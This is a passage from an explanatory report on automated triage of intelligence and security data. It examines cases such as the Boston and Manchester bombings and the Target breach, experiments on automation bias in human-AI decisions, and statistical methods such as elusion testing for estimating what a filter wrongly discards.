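The extra letter in Tsarnayev should not have prevented a match with Tsarnaev. The surnames differ by one change in nine letters, a similarity of 89% by the measure described earlier, so a matching tool with a threshold of 78% would have connected them. The wrong birth year may have been a bigger obstacle, because matching tools use dates of birth to separate people with similar names. Border officials installed software for Russian names on 9 May 2013, 24 days after the bombing.

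People could also have corrected the error. The National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the central US database of known and suspected terrorists, told the FBI that Tsarnaev had been nominated for inclusion. The FBI had his correct name and birth date, but it did not offer them and the center did not ask for them.

Accounts differ on what happened to the original, correctly spelled alert. ABC's Good Morning America reported that it had expired before he came back. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that the alert still notified the officer in Boston of his return. The accounts could both be right if the alert stopped appearing to airport officers but kept notifying the person who had placed it.

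An airport examination might not have exposed Tsarnaev. He opened the YouTube account on which he collected jihadist videos only after he returned, so officers could not have found it that day. They might have prompted the FBI to look at him again, but FBI officials said his travel alone would not have justified reopening the case. The committee concludes that nobody can say whether a second look would have prevented the bombing.

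Another official review, by the internal watchdogs of the Intelligence Community, CIA, DOJ and DHS, was less critical of the agencies. The *Statement of the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2014) found that they had generally shared information. The two findings are compatible, because an agency can send a warning to the right database and still lose it among the other names there.

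### Manchester: the right name, too late

Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a suicide bomb at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. MI5, the British domestic security service, had investigated him in 2014 and closed his case, making him one of more than 20,000 "closed subjects of interest". The Irish Times' *MI5 might have been able to stop Manchester attack, report finds* describes a review that used software in the weeks before the bombing to search for closed subjects who deserved another look. The review identified Abedi as one of a small number, but the meeting to discuss the results was due on 31 May, nine days after the attack.

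The details come from David Anderson, a barrister and former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whom the government asked to check the internal reviews by MI5 and the police. Pollstar, a concert trade magazine, quotes him describing the method as "targeted data exploitation". MI5 has not published how it scored people, so the case does not show how often the method works.

The base rate in the exercise was much the same as in the invented office. Besides Abedi, one other attacker in 2017 was a closed subject, Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster in March. Two attackers among 20,000 people is 0.01%. Even a list of 100 names that included both men would have had a precision of only 2%, so MI5 had good reason to have people discuss the names before acting on them.

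But discussion takes time, and the earlier formula for total recall leaves time out. An office that wants to prevent attacks needs one more factor:

recall in time = total recall × share of recognised items that analysts reach before it is too late

Total recall in the invented office was 60%. If its analysts reach a quarter of the recognised items too late, timely recall is only 45%. Discussing flagged names once a month adds an average wait of about two weeks, however good the office's software is.

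MI5 also received newer intelligence about Abedi twice in the months before the bombing, but judged that it concerned possible crime rather than terrorism. The UK government's *Statement on reviews into the attacks in Manchester and London* calls that intelligence highly relevant in retrospect. Nothing published indicates that anyone combined it with the result of the data exercise. If someone had, Abedi might have looked urgent enough to discuss before 31 May.

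Official assessments differ on whether the attack could have been prevented. MI5 judged that it would probably not have stopped the plot even if it had reopened the case. Anderson (2017), in *Statement by David Anderson Q.C. on publication of his Report*, thought it "conceivable" that the attack could have been averted. Sir John Saunders's public inquiry, in its 2023 volume on radicalisation and preventability, found that an MI5 officer's failure to write up one piece of intelligence promptly was a significant missed opportunity to take action that might have prevented the attack. The inquiry could not say that the action would have succeeded.

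Later reforms focused partly on the same weakness. The areas Anderson (2019) studied in most depth in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take* included the use of data and the management of closed subjects.

### Target: alarms without action

In the Target case, an alarm reached the right team, a corporate SOC, in time. In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer. According to the US Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relied partly on press accounts of the alarms, a malware detector raised the first on 30 November, when the thieves installed the software that would send the data out. It raised more on 2 December, when the data began to leave. A monitoring team in India warned Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not stop the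 theft. The company learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it, because the public record does not include how many alarms the team received that week or what share were false. According to the same press accounts, the detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. More automation might therefore have prevented the theft, although automatic deletion can also remove legitimate programs and interrupt a business.

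The lesson applies only partly to intelligence work. Target's analysts could have inspected the server named in an alarm, whereas an intelligence analyst with an ambiguous report about a stranger often has nothing comparable to inspect. In both settings, though, an accurate tool helps only if the people who receive its output are ready to act on it.

### Israel and the reliance on technical collection

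Some critics blame Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, on excessive reliance on technical collection. Israel watched the Gaza border with cameras, sensors and intercepts, and the critics argue that these displaced human sources and sceptical judgement. There is some evidence for this. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stopped listening to the handheld radios of Hamas fighters about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. Any warnings in that radio traffic would have been lost before triage, because the unit was no longer collecting it.

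Other evidence suggests that Israel misjudged intelligence it already had, rather than failing to collect it. In November 2023 the same newspaper reported that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year in advance, and that officials had dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a superior officer played down her warning. Both the plan and the warning reached people who read and understood them. In findings published in February 2025, the Israeli army also stressed a long-standing and mistaken belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

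The army was investigating itself, and its findings do not establish how much blame political leaders shared. Still, the evidence for a mistaken assumption is stronger than the evidence for a failure of technology. The two explanations also overlap, since the decision to ignore the radios probably reflected the same belief that Hamas posed little immediate danger. Better sorting software might not have helped, because a classifier trained on the decisions of analysts who thought an invasion unlikely would have learned to give signs of one a low score.

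### Signals, noise and hindsight

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the difficulty that all these cases share. She used "signal" to mean evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" to mean the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around it. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American officials had many signals, but they also had plausible evidence that Japan would strike elsewhere. It became easy to tell the signals from the noise only after the attack.

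Her kind of noise, reasonable but mistaken interpretations of important items, is harder to filter out than the repetitive false alarms in a SOC. A filter can discard thousands of alerts from a backup program without much risk. Washington thought Hasan might be researching Islam, MI5 thought the reports about Abedi might concern ordinary crime, and Israeli officers thought the Hamas plan might be an aspiration. In each case, a person had already received the item, together with the competing explanation.

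An inquiry starts with the attacker's name and collects everything about him, setting aside the thousands of documents about other people that analysts also read. The Webster Commission disagreed with some of the two San Diego reviewers' decisions, but said it could not judge whether those decisions were reasonable without the nearly 20,000 other documents the reviewers had read in the sixteen months to mid-June 2009. In the last six of those months, when Hasan and Aulaqi were corresponding, their 18 messages made up about a quarter of one percent of what the reviewers read. The Conversation's *The Manchester bombing* applies the idea of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, to the findings about Abedi.

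Inquiries also choose their cases by the outcome. Suppose investigators find the same warning sign in the files of both closed subjects who attacked in 2017. If 5% of all 20,000 closed subjects have that sign, it applies to 1,000 people, 998 of whom did not attack anyone. Investigators who read only the two attackers' files would not see this, and might conclude that MI5 should act on every such sign. To learn how common the sign is, they would have to read a sample of the other files, which an inquiry into an attack seldom has reason to do.

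Failures alone also don't show how often triage succeeds. MI5 and the police stopped 20 Islamist plots in the four years to October 2017, according to Anderson. Some of those investigations may have begun with an item that software flagged for an analyst, but the agencies rarely disclose this because it would help future plotters. When officials do describe a success, they choose which one. The school plot that the FBI's director credits to tip-line software is a case selected for its outcome, as is the failure at Fort Hood.

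In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that reforms after a failure often create the conditions for a different one. If an agency becomes more sensitive to warnings, for example, it raises more false alarms, and leaders learn to discount them. An office that lowers its threshold for passing on warnings after an attack faces the same trade-off.

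Case studies can still show where a particular warning stopped, as the records of Fort Hood and Boston do in detail. They are much less useful for showing how often filters lose warnings, because some lost warnings leave no record. When the FBI reviewed the Fort Hood shooting, all 18 messages were still in its database. The GCHQ system described earlier, by contrast, automatically discarded every communication that did not match a known target. If one of those had come from a future attacker, no inquiry could have found it.

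## Do analysts notice when the tool is wrong?

Experiments can measure how often people catch a tool's mistakes because the researchers know the right answer for every item. Inquiries can trace a single lost warning, but they can't measure this rate. In the experiments below, people caught many of the mistakes on items they were shown, but a tool's verdict often misled them or made them less careful. They would have almost no chance of catching a mistake about an item the tool didn't show them.

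### Wrong verdicts and unseen items

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion article about choosing military targets by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, separates two problems. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software shows her only one target, which she can only approve or reject. He describes this as a failure "in which options never appear at all".

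Talbert's example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software monitored a hotel's surveillance cameras for a man from the other team. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. Later, data from another sensor suggested that he had left the building. An analyst then rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst had the skill to identify him earlier, but had no reason to look at that camera until the other sensor reacted. Talbert offers this single case as an illustration.

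Training against automation bias teaches people to question the tool's verdict by opening the evidence, forming their own view and remembering how often the tool errs. They can only do this with items they see, so even perfect training would not recover the two important items that the filter hides each day in the invented office.

Training might help a little by making analysts suspicious of the filter itself, so they search the withheld items more often. But an analyst who doesn't know what to search for is unlikely to find an item that matters, because only about one in 50,000 withheld items does.

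Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require software to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes more time. The requirement applies to what the software displays, so it can help where training cannot. In a real queue, though, the two problems are less distinct than he suggests. An analyst can scroll down to the 501st item in a ranked list or reopen an alert that the software closed. Whether she "can see" an item depends partly on how much effort it takes and whether anything prompts her to look.

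### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into two kinds. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines an error of commission as acting on a tool's wrong advice without checking it against other information. For example, a tool might label a backup program as an attack, and the analyst might disconnect the server without checking. An error of omission is a failure to act because the tool gave no alert. For example, an analyst might miss a strange login that the tool didn't flag, even though the login records are open on her other screen.

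Talbert cites a deadly error of commission from 2003. Crews of the Patriot air defence system trusted its automatic threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down.

A "harmless" verdict has features of both kinds, because it is advice that analysts follow by doing nothing. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the tool had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% without the tool.

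People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice even where it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

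### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both kinds of error mainly through attention. They reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once, because the tasks they do by hand compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst with a full queue, a report due and a ringing phone may neglect the triage tool because it seems to run by itself.

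Experience on the job can make this worse. Suppose one in every 1,000 items a tool clears is a mistake, and an analyst checks 20 cleared items a day. She will find an error about once every 50 working days. On the other days she finds nothing and has less time for the rest of her queue. Her checks are likely to become quicker and less frequent, even if she never decides to trust the tool.

A reliable tool gets less scrutiny than an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An office may still be better off with the more accurate tool, but by less than its accuracy suggests. If one tool is wrong on 10 items in 100 and analysts catch 60% of its mistakes, 4 get through. If another is wrong on 2 and analysts catch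 only 20%, an average of 1.6 get through. Analysts will also be slow to notice if the more accurate tool gets worse.

According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera also found that people over-trust a tool more when its output is harder to check. This makes automation bias a greater concern in intelligence work than in a SOC, where analysts can usually check a tool's output much faster.

### How much of the decision to automate

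Researchers commonly divide a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a SOC, software might collect the logs for an alert, estimate how suspicious they look, recommend closing the alert, then close it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments on how people perform as automation reaches later stages or does more within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

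If this holds for triage, a tool that shows an analyst the relevant login records is safer than one that recommends closing the alert. Staff at a university SOC made a similar distinction when they used an assistant called the Companion, reusing its evidence far more often than its verdicts.

But the four stages fit filtering badly. A filter selects information, which is the first stage and falls on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found. That side is still not safe for withheld items, because people can recover from a failure only if they notice it, and when a filter wrongly withholds an item, nothing on the screen shows the mistake.

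Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. An intelligence office, with its shifts, supervisors and separate databases, is surely complex enough to qualify. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that any laboratory effect would be the same size there, but a weaker reason to dismiss the general pattern, which appears across many experiments and which attention could plausibly explain.

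The timing of a failure may also matter. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly, and compared wrong advice with missing advice. Their setup is closer to an analyst's situation than an experiment with frequent errors, because an analyst may use a tool for three months without finding a serious mistake before an important one occurs.

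### Rare targets

Even without advice from an automated tool, people miss rare things more often, because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task that resembles baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

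This is one argument for filtering. Important items make up 0.01% of everything that reaches the invented office and 1.6% of what the filter passes on, so analysts who read the filtered queue see them more often. A stricter threshold would raise the share again, but analysts might find fewer important items. Suppose they miss 30% of the important items in a queue of 500 that contains 8. They find 5.6 on average. The higher threshold described earlier leaves a queue of 100 items, 6 of them important. Even if the miss rate falls to 16%, analysts find only about 5.

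The same effect makes it harder to check the items a filter discards. Only 2 of the 99,500 discarded items (0.002%) matter, a far smaller share than in any of the three conditions Wolfe and his colleagues compared. A person who reviews them is likely to overlook some of the filter's mistakes.

The experiment used pictures, so it applies most directly to imagery analysts who search for a vehicle or a missile launcher. Reading a message is a different task, and the evidence on text and alerts is mixed. Layman and Roden found no clear drop in detection when true login alarms were less common, but even then one alarm in seven was true.

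### Who changes their mind about an aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports two linked experiments on how people respond to advice in a simple military task. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They saw a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each.

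After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their mind. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether the recommendation was right

The main measure was how often people switched their answer. Horowitz and Kahn expected this to depend on a person's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. They interpret the results as showing that beginners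 tend to be averse to using AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts come closest to relying on it the right amount.

The curve shows who switches answers, but this doesn't establish over-reliance, because the measure counts changes to the right answer as well as changes to the wrong one. Participants also had good reason to accept help, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and refusing looks like the greater mistake if she believes the adviser has been tested extensively. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and few had the expertise to which the 16% applies.

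People changed their answers most often to follow a well-tested human analyst, so they did not favour machines in general. When the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often, except when the adviser was the well-tested human, where skill made no difference.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Their main test used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture.

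When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the rounds the researchers counted, including those where the advice was right. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

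Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the counted rounds and civilians in 45.1%. The researchers conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

The number of rounds casts doubt on the paper's description of its analysis as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the AI was right or wrong at random, and there were only two possible answers, it should have contradicted people about half the time. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580. About 790 of those should have qualified, but the paper counts 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516.

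These totals match the number of all rounds with AI advice, so the rates may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant from the start. If they do, a person who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The aversion figures would then be much too high, and the groups could differ even though their rates are equal. The figures for wrong advice would be too low, because they would include people who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI. After correction, the cadets might still do better on wrong advice, but the claim about aversion would not hold.

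The reason for the cadets' advantage is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and a person who can identify the aircraft needs less advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

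### Threat reports with a human or an AI label

van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, used a task closer to a security analyst's work. They gave 57 master's students in computer science eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each described a software flaw and what was known about attacks that used it. The students had to judge how likely attackers were to exploit the flaw. They had received about three hours of training the day before, and could use the centre's own scoring table, which asks questions such as whether code for an attack is available.

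Every report came with a recommendation of "medium" or "high". The researchers attributed half of these to a human analyst with more than 15 years of experience and the rest to an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. They reversed half of the centre's original ratings to create wrong advice.

Labelling advice as AI multiplied the odds that students would disagree with it by about 1.9. A student who would reject 40% of the human's recommendations, for example, would reject about 56% of the algorithm's. The students did not rate the AI's advice as more biased than the human's, so they may not have noticed that they treated the two differently.

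The odds that students disagreed with the advice were only about 1.4 times as high when it was wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, and the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a doubling of the odds. Still, the students did not clearly distinguish right advice from wrong, even though they had time, training and a scoring table. Advice counted as wrong if it differed from the centre's rating, which is itself partly expert judgement, so in some cases a student may have had a reasonable argument for the altered version.

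Students with security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing with the tool compared with students without it. The researchers found no sign that these students were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Experience with machine learning made no measurable difference.

### What experience changes

The experiments' results differ because researchers measured different things. Over-reliance is clearest where they planted a wrong verdict and counted how many people accepted it, while aversion appears where they gave the same advice under two labels.

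| Study | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft phishing trial | 167 professional security analysts | Missed more malicious emails when the tool had labelled them harmless |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 members of the public | Switched most often after AI advice if they had a moderate background in AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often |
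| van Gerwen and colleagues | 57 master's students | Disagreed more with advice labelled as AI |

Of the four studies, only the Microsoft trial used working analysts, and none used intelligence analysts. All four tested advice on items that people could see, so they don't show whether people notice an important item that the tool fails to flag, which is the more common danger in triage.

Two other studies, both described by van Gerwen and colleagues, included professionals. Whyte gave military professionals and other workshop participants a scenario about a conflict in cyberspace. They were averse to intelligence from an algorithm unless they believed that humans had helped produce it, even though the information was the same. Ranade and colleagues found that cybersecurity experts judged fake, machine-written threat reports to be as true as authentic ones. Distrust of machines does little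 to protect readers who do not recognise that a machine wrote the text, or who cannot see what is wrong with it.

Experience does not reliably make people better at noticing errors. Skill at the task seems to help when the answer is clearly visible, as it was for the cadets. But students with security experience were more willing to agree with the advice on the threat reports, whether it was right or wrong, and professional analysts missed nearly half of the planted errors in the phishing trial. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners.

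### Does debiasing work?

Any remedy has to make analysts better at telling the tool's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Making them more suspicious of the tool is easier but achieves much less. Suppose a tool clears 1,000 items and is wrong about 10 of them. After a warning, an analyst overrules 5% of its verdicts, but she still can't tell which ones are wrong. On average, she will catch half an error and overrule about 50 correct verdicts.

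The evidence on whether training prevents automation bias is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful because of the cadets' results. But they compared two existing groups rather than assigning people to training, so their experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. A stronger test would train half of a group of working analysts and plant the same errors in everyone's queue some months later.

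Explanations are a popular remedy because an analyst who can see a tool's reasons should be able to spot bad ones. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Technical explanations can overload readers, and simplistic ones can reassure them without giving them anything to check. Both can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. The wrongly cleared emails in the Microsoft trial also came with explanations.

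Intelligence agencies also promote structured methods to discipline their analysts' reasoning. According to van Gerwen and colleagues, Karvetski and others tested such methods and found them ineffective, and in some respects harmful to analysts' probability judgements. The test did not concern advice from AI, but it suggests that a checklist can look rigorous without correcting a bias.

Another option is to have the analyst record a judgement before the software can influence her. Talbert proposes a limited form, in which she sees the tool's recommendation but not its confidence score until she has recorded a judgement. He presents no trial of it. Answering first may reduce the influence of a bad verdict, but in the aircraft experiments, where participants answered before they saw any advice, some still switched to a wrong answer.

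The most promising approach in Romeo and Conti's review is to get people to verify the advice themselves, because putting more effort into verification made them less likely to accept wrong recommendations. A tool can encourage this by linking each claim to the original record, or by prompting the analyst to identify the evidence for her decision. But if she spends an extra 30 seconds on each of 500 items, she adds more than four hours to the day's work. An office that bought the tool to save those hours will be tempted to drop the checks. If it keeps them, it will probably have to reserve them for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

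## How can an organisation find out what its filter discards?

An office can measure what its filter loses only if someone assesses items that analysts would normally never see. The invented office's ordinary records list only the 8 important items that reached its analysts, so the filter's recall calculated from them is 100%, as it would be if only one important item had got through.

An organisation can partly find out what its filter misses by reading a sample of the discarded items, planting test items or running old cases through the filter. It can also estimate the number of misses by comparing the results of two separate searches.

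### Grading a tool on what it chose to show

Computer scientists call this gap in the records the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, explain it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if a judge releases him, so its records cannot show whether defendants kept in jail would have returned. Medicine has long known a closely related problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients who tested positive on an initial test, they rarely discover the sick people the initial test missed, so it looks more sensitive than it is.

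A child-protection hotline is closer to the FBI tip line. Social services learn what was happening in a family only if a screener decides the call deserves investigation. In simulations of this situation, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that models did worse when they could learn only from the outcomes of investigated cases. A model that predicted the screener's decision instead was the one exception, because those decisions are always recorded. AACT, the tool at Sophos, also predicts analysts' decisions, so it repeats their oversights.

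*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a method that relies on cases where experts consistently make the same decision. The method did best in every simulation except one, which the paper calls its failure mode. Its obvious weakness is that the experts may all make the same mistake. An organisation would have trouble noticing this because, as the paper points out, nobody can assess the accuracy of either the people or the machine on cases without outcomes.

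The gap grows if an office retrains the filter on its own results. Say that 1,000 threats arrive in a year, half by email and half by phone, and that the filter passes 90% of the emails but only 20% of the calls. Analysts find 450 emails and 100 calls, so calls make up 18% of the known threats instead of 50%. If the system also adds every discarded item to the training data with the label "harmless", 400 of the 500 threatening calls will be mislabelled. The next version of the filter will probably score calls even lower.

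The records are also biased towards the tool that produced them. Suppose a new filter selects 500 items, 300 of which the old filter also selected, and those 300 include 7 of the 8 known important items. The new filter appears to have missed one. But nobody has read the other 200 items, which might include both important items that the old filter missed.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry from his work for a company that was exploring AI for decisions on very small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, repayment records showed who was right, but when it would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record to check. Statistics can then only set limits on how well the AI would have done, and the limits widen as the number of such cases grows.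 Triage offices are better off than lenders because an analyst can open the 200 unread items, if the system kept them.

An office can also compare two filters without knowing how much either misses. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial can measure the difference between two ways of working even when many outcomes stay hidden. The invented office could send each incoming item to one of two filters at random for 100 days. Each filter would receive about 500 important items. If analysts found 400 through the first and 300 through the second, the office would know the first was better by about 100 items. It would not know that each filter had received about 500 important items, so it could not tell whether the first filter's recall was 80% or 40%.

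Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between people, in a method they call contraction. Suppose two analysts receive similar piles of 1,000 items, and one opens 800 while the other opens 500. To compare a tool with the stricter analyst, the office takes the 800 opened items, removes the 300 that the tool scores lowest, and counts the important ones among the remaining 500. The first analyst has already judged every item in this test. However, the method needs an analyst who opens a large share of the items, and in the invented office nobody reads below the threshold.

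*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which an exact answer is possible when only some items have verdicts. The recorded information must account for which items got a verdict, and every kind of item must have had some chance of getting one. A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because items below it have no chance of a verdict, but reading some discarded items at random gives them one.

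### Sampling the discarded items

Lawyers already do this. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for relevant documents, and it discards most of them unread. To check the search, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents, which they call an elusion test. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which a court found such a test reasonable and proportionate. The calculation is short:

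elusion rate = important items in the sample ÷ items in the sample

estimated misses = elusion rate × number of discarded items

It works badly when important items are very rare. If the invented office reads 1,000 of its 99,500 discarded items, its chance of finding neither of the 2 important ones is about (98,500 ÷ 99,500)², or 98%. A clean sample also proves little. If a share p of the discarded items matters, the chance that 1,000 random items include none of them is:

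(1 − p)^1,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 1,000. By the statistical rule of three, a clean sample of n items gives 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 3 ÷ n. For the invented office, 3 in 1,000 means about 300 missed items. Its filter passed on 8, so the clean sample is consistent with a recall anywhere from below 3% to 100%.

The same rule shows how many items an office must read to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

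| Share of discarded items that matter | Items to read |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 (the invented office) | 150,000 |

If the invented office spent a tenth of its reading time on a random sample of discarded items, it would read 50 a day and need about eight years to read 150,000. Random sampling becomes increasingly burdensome when relevant documents are very rare, according to an article from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic document review.

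An office can get faster results by counting the failed attempts its filter discards, because these are more common than successful attacks. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, only 0.01% of alerts were true attacks, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that another 27% were attempts that did not lead to a compromise. A modest sample could show how often the filter discards failed attempts, and a rise in that rate would be a useful warning. But the office could not assume that the filter misses successful attacks at the same rate, because some attacks succeed by looking different from the ones that fail.

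*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (Favro, 2023) describes a disputed test in an American patent case, where the court had appointed Favro to settle disagreements over documents. One company, Deal Genius, had set aside 590,706 documents as irrelevant. It read a random sample of 2,397 and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The other side then proposed a new search term, which brought up 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

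Favro thought this raised questions about the test's reliability. But a sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, and the sample had already implied that many relevant documents remained. Favro estimated that there were about 530 in a pile that had by then grown to 662,502 documents. Because that estimate rested on only two finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents in that round, so even at the lowest figure, the round missed more than it found. The 0.08% rate sounded reassuring only because nearly everything in the pile was irrelevant.

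Some of that material should not have been there, because Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, including emails from outside the period in dispute. If an office can safely halve the pile by first removing items it already knows to be irrelevant, a sample of the same size is twice as likely to include any given missed item.

Elusion tests also do not detect mistakes by the people who read what the filter passed on. ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. In the invented office, the filter discards 2 important items, and analysts recognise 6 of the 8 they receive. A perfect elusion test would find the 2 discarded items. Adding these to the 6 recognised gives 8 known important items, and so an estimated overall recall of 6 out of 8, or 75%. The true recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, because analysts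 wrongly dismissed another 2.

An office can improve its odds of finding important items that the filter discarded by reading more of the items just below the threshold, but only if the important ones tend to score close to it. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,500 discarded items scored only slightly too low, and that one of the two important items is among them. If analysts read 500 of those 2,000 and 500 of the other 97,500, they have a 25% chance of finding that item and a 0.5% chance of finding the other important one.

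To estimate totals from such a sample, they must weight each find by how unlikely they were to select it. A near miss counts as 4 items, and a find from further down counts as 195. Over 100 days they would find about 25 near misses, which gives a fairly good estimate of the true total of 100. They would usually find none or one of the 100 important items further down, so their estimate would be 0 or 195. The filter scored these items as plainly harmless, and they may well include new methods and skilful disguises.

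The sampled items should be mixed unmarked into the analysts' ordinary queue, because a visible "harmless" verdict makes people less careful. An analyst may still miss a weak signal, since she may reasonably see nothing in one of the five reports about the same man when she reads it alone. Checking a sampled item properly therefore includes searching for related ones, which takes longer than reading the item.

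### Planting test items

Real bombs in luggage are so rare that airports cannot use them to judge their baggage screeners. Many airports therefore use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

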